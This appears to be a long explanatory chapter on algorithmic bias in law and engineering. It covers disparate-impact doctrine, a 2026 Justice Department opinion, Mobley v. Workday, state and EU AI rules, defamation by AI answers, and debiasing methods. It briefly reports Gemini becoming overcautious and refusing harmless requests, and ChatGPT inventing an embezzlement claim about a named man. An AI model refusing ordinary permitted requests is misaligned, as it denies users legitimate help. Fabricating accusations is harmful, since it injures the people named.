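The rule ignores the number of applicants. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap between 60% and 42% would arise by chance about once in a hundred times. With 50 of each, it would arise about seven times in a hundred, too often to meet the usual standard for statistical significance, though the ratio is still 0.7. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance.

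The result also depends on which outcome is counted. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass, the ratio is 0.92, which easily satisfies the rule, although members of the second group fail five times as often. Small differences also multiply across stages. A CV filter and an interview with ratios of 0.85 each satisfy the rule, but an employer who uses both ends up with a ratio of about 0.72. A vendor that tests only its own filter would miss this.

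### Why data mining strains the law

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued that American law would often fail to address bias in data mining, in which a program searches large sets of records for patterns that predict something. Disparate treatment seldom applies, since the bias usually comes from old decisions, unrepresentative records or proxies. It would apply to an employer who deliberately skewed the data to hide his prejudice, but such an employer has easier ways to discriminate.

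A disparate impact claim looks more promising, but it is hard to win at the second step, when the employer can defend its practice as related to the job. The employer chooses something to predict, such as how long people stay in the job, and the program finds whatever predicts it. If the prediction is accurate and the target matters to the job, the employer has most of its defence. Suppose women leave a firm sooner because its managers treat them badly. A program could correctly predict shorter careers for female applicants and reject them for it, and its accuracy would count in the firm's favour.

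At the third step, applicants must name a better alternative without seeing the program or its data. Employers may also be reluctant to use race to correct a program, because that could be disparate treatment. Barocas and Selbst concluded that some of the worst cases, where a program accurately reflects an unjust society, might well be lawful.

The law professor Pauline Kim replied in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that a correlation should not be enough. She argued that an employer should have to show that its model is statistically valid and makes sense as a measure of something relevant. This requirement would help against the career-gap program, which predicted whom biased managers had hired in the past rather than who worked well. It would help less against the firm with the bad managers, since an employer can reasonably want employees to stay.

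Later research made the third step look easier. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and colleagues, including Kim and Barocas, pointed out that developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but treat particular groups differently. So a less harmful alternative often exists, and the developer is the one who can find it. They argue that the law should expect companies to search for such alternatives.

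### The federal government turns against disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to deprioritise enforcing it. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but it can change how agencies enforce one. In a letter to the EEOC's chair, the Democratic congressman Bobby Scott cited a September 2025 report that the agency would close workers' pending disparate-impact charges. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

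The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, made the legal argument on 9 June 2026. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects "without regard to an employer's likely intent".

Nearly every job requirement has an unequal effect on some group, and the Office's main worry is that employers who fear a lawsuit may start adjusting results by race. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that throwing out the results was itself racial discrimination. The Office reasons that if the government may not discriminate by race, it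 may not pressure employers into doing so either.

To keep Title VII constitutional, the Office reinterprets disparate impact as a way of detecting discrimination that was probably intentional. It sets three limits:

- The employer needs only a rational business reason. Background checks, aptitude tests and school-leaving requirements are presumptively related to the job, and only arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to it can create liability.
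- The applicant must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity, as opposed to outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The applicant must identify an alternative that has less impact and works equally well, taking cost into account. If the cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement prevails.

The link with intent comes mostly from the third limit. If an employer turns down an alternative that would cost nothing and work just as well, the Office thinks it is fair to infer that the employer wanted the unequal result. That inference is reasonable for a written test that an employer has picked by hand, but weaker for a model, because the firm may never have looked for an alternative or may have kept the old model out of inertia. The inference could therefore be drawn against a negligent company, while a company that knew about a serious disparity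 could avoid it if the fairer model was slightly less accurate.

### Is the opinion right about the statute?

The 1991 amendment is the hardest text for the Office to explain. Congress required the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is related to the job, which puts the burden of proof on the employer. A presumption that ordinary requirements are job-related shifts much of that burden back to the applicant. One of the Act's stated purposes was also to codify the idea of business necessity from *Griggs*, a case the employer lost despite a finding that it had no discriminatory intent.

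Office of Legal Counsel lawyers answer that the finding of no discriminatory intent was doubtful, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. The lawyers may be right about the company's motives, but the Supreme Court did not rely on those motives.

The third limit, that an alternative must be equally effective, has a similar problem. The Office cites *Wards Cove*, a 1989 decision that made these cases harder to win, but Congress told courts to judge alternatives by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. The wording dates from a 1988 opinion, but only four justices joined that part of it.

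The idea of disparate impact as "an evidentiary tool" comes from Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*. Scalia also doubted that the existing statute fit that description, since it gives employers no good-faith defence. An employer who proves that he never thought about race can still lose, which would be strange if the law's only purpose were to detect intentional discrimination.

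The Office has a better case on the original text and on the constitutional worry. The 1964 Act refers to decisions made "because of" race, and according to a history the opinion cites, the EEOC disagreed early on with the intent requirement. In 2015 the Supreme Court warned, in a housing case, that liability based on statistics alone could push people towards racial quotas. In 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, it read a results test in voting law as covering only cases that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The present Court might do the same to Title VII. But in the housing case it accepted disparate impact with safeguards, and it has never held that disparate impact is itself unconstitutional. Until it does, the Office's opinion reads more like a proposal to change the 1991 Act than an interpretation of it.

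### Whom the opinion binds

The opinion does not bind courts. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note by an employment law firm, describes it as binding only the EEOC, which had asked for it. By custom, other executive agencies also follow the Office's advice. The government's personnel office, OPM, has already cited the opinion in removing references to the 1978 guidelines from its rules on federal hiring. But as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes, the opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private or state-law claims. Applicants can still sue, but now without the EEOC's help.

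The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines themselves. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the agency's agenda projected a final rule on the guidelines' interpretive parts in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review. The EEOC had already voted in October 2026 to drop its 2012 guidance on when employers may reject people for their criminal records.

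If the withdrawal goes through, the four-fifths rule will lose its official status at the EEOC, but the 1991 Act will be unchanged. The guidelines never had the force of a statute, because Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules only about procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The agency also wants to stop collecting employers' figures on the race and sex of their staff, which could do more damage to future cases because proof of an unequal effect starts with figures like these. The law firm Seyfarth calls them the government's most comprehensive source of such information.

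### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a company that helps employers handle applications, and got none of them. He was already doing one of the jobs as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He sued Workday, but not the employers, in 2023.

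The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) allowed Mobley to argue that Workday's software had a disparate impact by race, age and disability, but dismissed his claims that the company had intentionally discriminated by race and age. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about the effects, but Judge Rita Lin wrote that awareness is not enough under existing precedent. In the terms of the Model Penal Code, he had alleged knowledge where the law required purpose. He may ask to restore the intent claims if Workday's documents support them.

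The order also deals with proxies. Workday objected that Mobley had never disclosed his race or age. Lin found it plausible that the software could infer both from his CV, which said he had graduated from Morehouse in 1995. Morehouse is one of the historically Black colleges that served as clues to race in the CV experiment with language models.

Workday argued that discrimination law covers employers and that it only sells software. Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the job of rejecting applicants. She asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they would not have discriminated intentionally, and without liability for agents it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The maker of a spreadsheet would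 not be an agent, even if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective age discrimination claim. She described their shared question as whether the system "has a disparate impact on applicants over forty", as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. Workday replied that the federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts agree. Lin disagreed, and Law360's running record of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, reports that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

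On 22 June 2026, Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the case had gained three plaintiffs, a federal claim of sex discrimination, and California claims of sex, race and age discrimination. Workday argued that under California law it could be liable only if its customers were, but Lin held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring. She dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans only because nobody had asked permission to add it.

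The suit therefore depends on discriminatory effect, and the intent claims remain excluded. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion may affect the suit less than one would expect. The large collective claim is about age, and the Office says in a footnote that it is not addressing the age law. The federal disability claims also rest on a separate statute. The race and sex claims under Title VII would be more at risk if the Supreme Court adopted the Office's reading.

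Plaintiffs may struggle more with proof than with legal doctrine. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November in which Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the collective of more than 15,000 people and to refuse wider classes. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them, since each employer decides whether to turn the features on. It also says the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data do not include it, and that plaintiffs report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

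That last comparison proves little, because people who join such a case have mostly been rejected. Their stories would look alike even if the software had rejected twice as many older applicants. A proper test would compare rejection rates among everyone who applied. Workday has done some bias testing, but Lin ruled in June that lawyers' confidentiality protects the results. The ruling may follow ordinary rules of evidence, but it keeps the people trying to prove an effect from seeing the company's measurements of it. A hearing on both filings is due on 9 March 2027.

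### Texas and the other states

States can make their own discrimination law, and they have chosen different tests.

| State | What the law does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Bans developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Illinois | Bans employers' use of AI that has the effect of discriminating, and of postcodes as a stand-in for protected groups | In force since 1 January 2026 |
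| California | Applies existing employment law, including disparate impact, to automated decisions | Rules in force since 1 October 2025 |
| Colorado | The 2024 act required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, including unequal effects | Replaced in May 2026 before it took effect; narrower law due on 1 January 2027 |

The Texas law states that a disparate impact alone is not enough to show intent. If a vendor's program rejected twice as many Black applicants as white ones and the vendor knew it, the state would need further evidence that the vendor wanted this result. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Federal employment law still applies in Texas, so an employer could comply with the state's AI law but still lose a Title VII case.

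In Illinois the same program could be unlawful because of its effects. Employers there must also tell people when they use AI in decisions about hiring, promotion or dismissal. Under California's rules, it is relevant whether an employer tested for bias, how well it tested and how it responded to the results. This gives companies more reason to look for problems than the Texas rule, under which they gain little by finding any.

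Colorado's first law went furthest. It would have required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. This standard was close to negligence, so a careful company could have produced unequal results without breaking the law. After two years of objections from business, legislators dropped the duty of care and kept mainly requirements for notices, explanations and a chance of human review. A rejected applicant may learn more about a decision under the new law but has to use other laws to challenge it.

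Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. The federal government has opposed several state efforts to regulate AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order does not cancel those laws.

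Most of these statutes deal with decisions about people. Of the four in the table, only the Texas statute would have much bearing on advice Anna gets from a search answer to lock her door.

### The European rule

European Union law calls disparate impact indirect discrimination. Under the 2000 directive on racial equality, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice would put people of a certain racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The definition does not mention intent, and the word "would" means that a rule can be challenged before it causes harm. The rule is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Requiring the means to be necessary is much stricter than requiring a rational reason, which would satisfy the Office of Legal Counsel.

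An electricity company in Bulgaria normally put its meters at a height of about 1.7 metres, but in a mostly Roma district it put them at six metres or more, saying that people there tampered with them. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice called the practice offensive and stigmatising. It told the Bulgarian court to consider whether the company had acted on stereotypes about Roma, which would make the practice direct discrimination. Otherwise, it could still be indirect discrimination if there were less insulting ways to prevent tampering. The woman who complained was not Roma, but she ran a shop in the district and suffered the same treatment as her neighbours.

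Karim would still have trouble using this law against the maker of a search assistant. The directive covers areas such as jobs, housing and services, and the company has not refused him any of them. The directive also does not cover different treatment based on nationality, so he would have to show that "Moroccan" referred to his ethnic origin. If a letting agent rejected him because of the assistant's advice, he would have a much clearer claim against the agent.

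The EU AI Act of 2024 instead imposes duties on companies before anyone complains. Systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit count as high-risk. Their makers must examine the training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Employers who use such systems must monitor them and assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

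Other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned certain uses, such as sorting people by race using their faces or fingerprints and predicting crimes solely from someone's personality or profile. Since August 2025 the makers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have had to document them and publish a summary of their training content. Makers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". A search assistant that gives advice about neighbours is not high-risk merely because its advice is prejudiced. The Digital Services Act, a separate law, requires Google to assess the risks its search engine poses to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. A regulator could use that duty to ask what Google tested before August 2026, though the duty would not entitle Karim to compensation.

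### False statements about named people

The law takes a different approach when a statement causes the injury. In 2010 a German businessman found that Google's autocomplete added "Scientology" and "fraud" to his name. He denied any connection with either. Google replied that the suggestions merely showed what other people had searched for.

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases, rejected this defence in 2013. It held that readers could take the suggestions to mean that a real connection existed, and that if none did, the suggestions violated the man's right to protect his personality and reputation. The court treated the suggestions as Google's own content because Google had written the software that produced them. Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance. Its duty normally began when someone told it about a violation, and if it then failed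 to act, it was liable even without proof that it wished the man harm.

In 2026, a Munich court held Google responsible for false claims about two publishers in an AI Overview. It had stronger grounds for treating the words as Google's own than the Federal Court of Justice had in its 2013 autocomplete case, because autocomplete had joined a name to a word that other people had typed, while the claims in the AI Overview appeared in none of its sources. The Munich ruling does not formally bind other German courts, so the Federal Court of Justice may still have to decide how far its 2013 rule applies to whole answers.

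American law gives companies more protection. Defamation there requires fault, though not a wish to injure. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in a Georgia court in 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned that the model made mistakes and the journalist had not believed the claim. The judge also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent or had known the statement was false.

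### Why a stereotyped group seldom has a claim

The businessman, the publishers and Walters were all named. Karim could bring a similar case if the assistant falsely told Anna that he had been to prison for burglary. The warning about Moroccans doesn't mention him, though it probably does him more harm than many false statements do to the people they name.

Defamation law protects an individual's reputation, so claimants have to show that readers would connect the statement with them personally. American courts sometimes let members of a small group, such as the six partners of a firm, sue over a statement about the group, but hardly ever members of a large one. German courts reason similarly about insults. In a 1995 case about the slogan "soldiers are murderers", the Federal Constitutional Court held that the larger the group, the less a remark affects each member personally.

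There are good reasons for the limit. Without it, any banker could sue over a remark that bankers are greedy, and judges would have to decide how true every generalisation about a nation or a religion was. These reasons are less convincing when a search engine attaches the same warning to a group thousands of times. One answer may harm each Moroccan only slightly, but the answers all affect the same people, and a court that considers one remark and one reader at a time will not add up the harm. A court also cannot easily call a warning like "Keep your door locked" false, because it is advice.

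Some countries do protect groups through criminal law. Germany punishes people who incite hatred against a national, racial or religious group, but only if they act intentionally. German lawyers define intention broadly enough to include foreseeing a result and accepting it, which comes close to recklessness, but carelessness is not enough. The law would therefore not cover a warning that an algorithm had learned to give without anyone at the company noticing. Defamation law would not cover it either, because although it does not always require a wish to harm, it does require an identifiable victim.

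European discrimination law can apply even when no victim has been identified. The director of Feryn, a Belgian firm that fitted garage doors, said publicly that he was not looking for Moroccans because his customers did not want them in their homes. No rejected applicant came forward, but a Belgian equality body sued. In 2008 the Court of Justice held that the statement was direct discrimination, since it would clearly discourage people from applying. The director's remark and the warning about Karim rest on much the same prejudice about Moroccans who come to the door. The court could act on the remark because an employer was describing whom he would hire. The rule does not cover a search company that gives the same impression to far more people, because the company is not offering Karim a job or a flat.

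## Can the associations be removed, and is removing them neutral?

The law gives Karim little help against a warning about Moroccans in general, so a lot depends on what companies do to their own systems. Some remedies only stop a system from showing a bad answer, while others change its training data, its instructions or the numbers inside it. Each remedy requires somebody to decide what the system should have produced instead, and in the United States that decision has become a political dispute.

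### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google's new Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief social architect, apologised on Twitter. According to PhoneArena's *Google Photos tags dark-skinned people as gorillas, executive apologizes*, he also said that the team had removed the "Gorilla" tag from its database.

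Eight years later, New York Times reporters tested the app on 44 pictures of people, animals and everyday objects (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023). Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the pictures included all of them. Apple's app couldn't find them either, though it did find a picture of Gorilla Tape by reading the words on it. Both apps recognised lemurs, which look less like people. Amazon's app returned a mixture of primates for "gorilla", and Microsoft's found no animals at all.

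Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the original training data contained too few photographs of Black people, and that too few employees tried the feature before its release. If they are right, the mistake was negligent. Google's spokesman said in 2023 that the benefit of labelling apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who later worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while", because people seldom need to find a gorilla and the mistake repeats a very old insult.

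Her argument is convincing for an emergency, but less so after eight years. Removing a label doesn't help a program tell people from animals, so the same weakness can appear in another product. A person familiar with Google's Nest security camera told the newspaper that the camera had mistaken some Black people for animals during internal tests, and that Google fixed the problem before customers could use the camera. The block also prevents outsiders from seeing whether the technology has improved. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision, suspected that Google and Apple could by then distinguish apes from people but were afraid of another mistake.

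Blocking works well for a program with a fixed list of labels, but less well for a language model, which can express the same prejudice in countless ways. Google could refuse to generate an answer to any search that begins "I'm alone with", but someone might type "an Algerian is giving me a lift" instead.

### Changing what the system learns from

A more thorough remedy is to correct the data. Google said it had diversified its collections of images, but gathering new data can cause harm too. In 2019 the company wanted more dark-skinned faces for a face-recognition feature on its phones, and the contractors it hired reportedly targeted homeless people and students. Google executives called this "very disturbing".

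Developers can balance text by adding a copy of each sentence with the sexes swapped. In the earlier nurse example, "he" and "she" would then each appear 100 times, so those sentences would not train a model to favor either pronoun. But a program that swaps every gendered word would also change "she is pregnant" to "he is pregnant", so someone has to decide which differences to keep.

Better data may not be enough to remove the associations. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* cites experiments in which language models selecting candidates came to favour some invented groups over others. The models could not have read anything about these groups, and the researchers had controlled the candidates' actual quality.

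### Taking gender out of a word

Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to correct a finished word embedding instead of its training text. They wanted "nurse" to be equally close to "he" and "she", but "father" to stay closer to "he", since being male is part of what the word means. They found that the differences between paired words such as "she" and "he" lie mostly along one direction. Their method subtracts the part along that direction from every word that should be neutral.

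Suppose the invented embedding from earlier, with its counts for "care" and "machine", had a third count for "smile", and that "she" is (4, 3, 5) and "he" is (3, 4, 5). The difference between them is (1, −1, 0). Dividing this by its length, √2, gives a gender direction g with a length of 1. The corrected version of a word w is

w′ = w − (w · g) g

where w · g means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If "nurse" is (12, 5, 6), then w · g is (12 − 5)/√2, or 7/√2. Multiplying this by g gives (3.5, −3.5, 0), and subtracting that from "nurse" leaves (8.5, 8.5, 6).

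| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (12, 5, 6) | (8.5, 8.5, 6) |
| receptionist | (10, 4, 7) | (7, 7, 7) |
| engineer | (5, 12, 1) | (8.5, 8.5, 1) |
| plumber | (4, 10, 1) | (7, 7, 1) |

All four words are now exactly as close to "she" as to "he". But the correction did not change the third number, which is still high for the two jobs stereotyped as female and low for the other two. The cosine similarity between "nurse" and "engineer" has risen from 0.67 to 0.93, but "nurse" and "receptionist" are still closer, at 0.99. Sorting the words into two groups by similarity would produce the same groups as before.

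Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found this problem in real embeddings. They examined two correction methods that had greatly reduced bias by their inventors' own measures. After correction, the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender and could be used to recover it. They concluded that the methods were "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it". A hiring program could still learn to treat receptionists and nurses alike and engineers differently, even if none of these words was closer to "she" than to "he".

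The correction in the toy example also removes too much. Before it, "nurse" had a stronger link with "care" than with "machine", which was true and useful, but now the two links are equal. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers for each word and lose much less. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that their corrected embeddings could still be used to group related ideas and solve analogies.

### What works on current language models?

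Developers of language models rely heavily on post-training, which improved GPT-3.5's direct answers about African Americans but left its judgements of their dialect about the same. More recent work suggests that a model does better if it also checks its own answers. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, such as imagining a person who defies the stereotype and concentrating on details about the individual. The researchers applied them to two Llama models and Qwen3.5-27B by training the models on 500 examples, putting a worked example in the prompt, or having the models revise their first answers using one of the techniques.

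Revision worked best, with or without the training, and beat 11 earlier methods on average across five bias tests. Training alone brought only modest gains. In the best results, average bias fell to 2% while the model still answered 90% of questions correctly on reasoning tests. The techniques also reduced bias by up to 14.8 percentage points for kinds of group that the examples had not covered.

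Revising the answer may matter more than the psychological technique used to prompt the revision. All five techniques performed about equally well on the smallest model. One of the best was "positive contact", which prompts the model to recall a pleasant meeting with a member of the group, even though it has never had one. Like the fall in Claude's scores when it reasoned first, these results show that a model can keep an association out of its answer, but not that the association is gone. Keeping it out of the answer would be enough for Karim if the search assistant revised every answer about neighbours. But each revision requires generating a second answer, so a company that wants to save money has to guess which questions need it.

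Telling a model to be fair takes less work but is less dependable. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that none of the instructions it tested worked consistently across models. *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (2025) tested four instructions on a Japanese data set. When they reduced the models' bias scores, accuracy on questions about Japanese customs tended to fall too, and it fell most with the instructions that reduced bias most. Part of the reason may be that some customs differ for men and women, so a model that ignores sex will get them wrong.

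Researchers can also subtract a bias direction from a model's internal numbers while it processes a sentence, using the same formula as for the word embedding, or permanently change a few of its stored numbers. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried both approaches, as well as instructions, on ten small models. They targeted one kind of bias at a time and then measured stereotypes about race, gender, religion and professions. The treatments sometimes reduced the targeted bias, but often increased another or made the models less coherent.

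They used a test called StereoSet, in which a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" has three possible continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant remark about dogs. The stereotype score S is the percentage of cases where the model prefers the stereotype to its opposite, and the ideal is 50. The coherence score L is the percentage where it prefers at least one of those two to the irrelevant remark. The overall score is

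L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Suppose a model starts with L = 90 and S = 65, for an overall score of 63. If a treatment lowers L to 70 and S to 50, the overall score rises to 70, even though the model now prefers nonsense 30% of the time instead of 10%. Anyone choosing a treatment should therefore look at L and S separately. Small side effects can also be noise, because the religion part has only 78 questions and a model with no real preference could easily score anywhere from 39 to 61.

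The loss of coherence is not inevitable. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports a method that reduced stereotype scores while changing coherence by 0.2 to 1.42 points. In the same comparison, BiasEdit, one of the methods Chand and colleagues used, reduced bias but made every model significantly less coherent.

### Gemini's historical pictures

Google's chatbot Gemini produced the best-known side effect of a correction. It began to generate pictures of people in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users had obtained pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), and had complained that Gemini apparently would not generate pictures of white people. Google then switched off pictures of people.

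In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice-president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that Google had tuned the system so that a request for football players, for example, would show people of more than one ethnicity. He said the tuning did not account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests that it treated as sensitive.

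Somebody at Google deliberately chose to vary the people in the pictures, whereas an image generator can learn to draw mostly white doctors without anyone intending it. But Google did not intend the false pictures, since the measure would have fully achieved its purpose if the Vikings had stayed white. Google was probably negligent, because people often ask for historical scenes and testing a few such requests would have revealed the fault.

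Marc Andreessen, an investor who advised Donald Trump, disagreed. "It's 100% intentional," he said on a podcast, as quoted in WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*. He described teams who write policies and encode them in the systems. Google has confirmed that it had such a policy, but not that the policy was, in Andreessen's words, "Everybody has to be Black". Andreessen treated the intention to vary the pictures as an intention to produce every picture that resulted.

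Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not think bias had to be intentional. He told staff that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public (2024). The warning about Karim should be judged the same way. If a system draws a Black family on request but refuses to draw a white one, changing only the race changes the answer, and white users have a fair complaint whatever Google intended. Google could have done better by varying people's appearance only when neither the request nor history determined it.

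### Is the correction itself discrimination?

Critics argue that a developer who adjusts results by race or sex is doing deliberately what the model did by accident, and that if intent makes discrimination worse, the adjustment is worse than the original skew. The Office of Legal Counsel raised a similar worry about employers who adjust their results to avoid lawsuits. Defenders reply that a developer who knows about a skew and leaves it in place has also made a choice.

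The defenders are right that leaving a setting untouched does not make it neutral. Suppose that 55% of a country's doctors are men, but men make up 70% of the doctors in an image generator's training pictures and 95% of the doctors it generates. The developer could leave the figure at 95%, lower it to 70% to match the training pictures, lower it to 55% to match the profession, or show equal numbers of men and women. Even the 95% figure depends on which pictures the developer collected and how the program chooses among likely images.

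But a correction can be worse than leaving the skew alone. A developer who aims for 50% has to decide that 50% is right, and can make mistakes that doing nothing would have avoided, as Google did with the Vikings. The defenders' argument shows only that "we didn't touch it" is a poor excuse once a company knows about the problem, not which correction the company should make.

The critics' argument applies to some corrections much more than others. In the nurse example, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 lowers the share of "she" from 99% back to 90% without any rule about sex. An instruction never to infer danger from nationality alone protects Germans and Moroccans equally. These measures remove a difference in treatment, so calling them discrimination would be odd, even though a developer has to test different groups to check whether they work.

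Adding Black or female doctors to pictures does take account of race or sex, but it also matters what anyone loses as a result. No white doctor loses a job because a picture shows a Black one. The critics' case is much stronger against a hiring program that adds five points to every Black applicant's score, because a particular white applicant may then miss an interview. Pictures can still do representational harm, for example by leaving a group out altogether, but showing a more varied set of doctors does not do that.

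### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which uses the Gemini pictures as an example without naming Google. Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means being truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". The order defines DEI in AI to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", as well as discrimination by race or sex.

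The second principle says developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. It is more likely to apply to an attempt to remove a stereotype than to the stereotype itself, because almost every correction is intentional, while a model can absorb stereotypes from its training text without the developer intending it. The truthfulness requirement does not mention intent, so it could apply to a model that falsely told an official that Moroccans are dangerous. Developers can also meet the second principle by disclosing their instructions to the model, which may let them keep a correction.

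Senator Edward Markey objected that the order was itself political. In a letter to Anthropic published by his office (2025), he called it "patently unconstitutional" and said the government should not use its purchases to press companies to adopt political viewpoints. The order invites this objection because it demands neutrality but names only one side's ideas as dogma. Still, the government has to choose which models to buy, and it is reasonable to want accurate ones.

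Developers said little about the order at first. OpenAI believed its work to make ChatGPT objective already fitted the order, and Microsoft declined to comment, according to Value the Markets' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*. Musk's xAI pointed to its praise for Trump's wider AI plans but did not say how the order would affect Grok.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget director, tells agencies how to carry out the order and gives them until 11 March 2026 to update their buying rules. Sellers must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. For riskier uses, agencies can also ask for the model's hidden instructions and the results of bias tests. The memo expires after two years unless the budget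 director extends it.

Some agencies ask for more than political balance. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires contractors to test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias" and to correct any bias the government finds at their own expense. The clause implements an order against "woke AI", but it would also require a contractor to fix a model that stereotyped Moroccans.

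The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies, repeatedly changed the wording of its AI clause. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* explains that the March 2026 draft gave DEI as an example of dogma and the June draft did not. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the version due to take effect on 19 October also dropped the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". The requirements in that version are closer to a duty of care than to a rule about intent. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually, and must report within seven days any material change that makes its output more biased. The government may also run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content".

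The Pentagon stayed closer to the original. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a 20 October memo that says compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and provides template contract terms, which officials can adapt to the risk of each purchase. All these rules apply to what the government buys. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to everyone else.

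### When should an accurate statistic count?

Both sides of the dispute can agree that a model should not say false things, but some associations are accurate. The technology does not settle what to do with those, so developers have to decide. In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025), researchers adjusted language models towards either an equal split or real-world statistics. DistilBERT, a small older model, averaged 0.79 on general language tests before the adjustment, 0.79 with the equal split and 0.80 with the real-world figures.

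If someone asks what share of nurses are women, the model should give the true figure. It should do the same if someone asks how many people convicted of burglary in their country are foreign citizens, though a good answer would add that convictions also depend on whom the police investigate. Hiding such figures would mislead the person asking and make it harder for anyone to notice inequality or argue about its causes.

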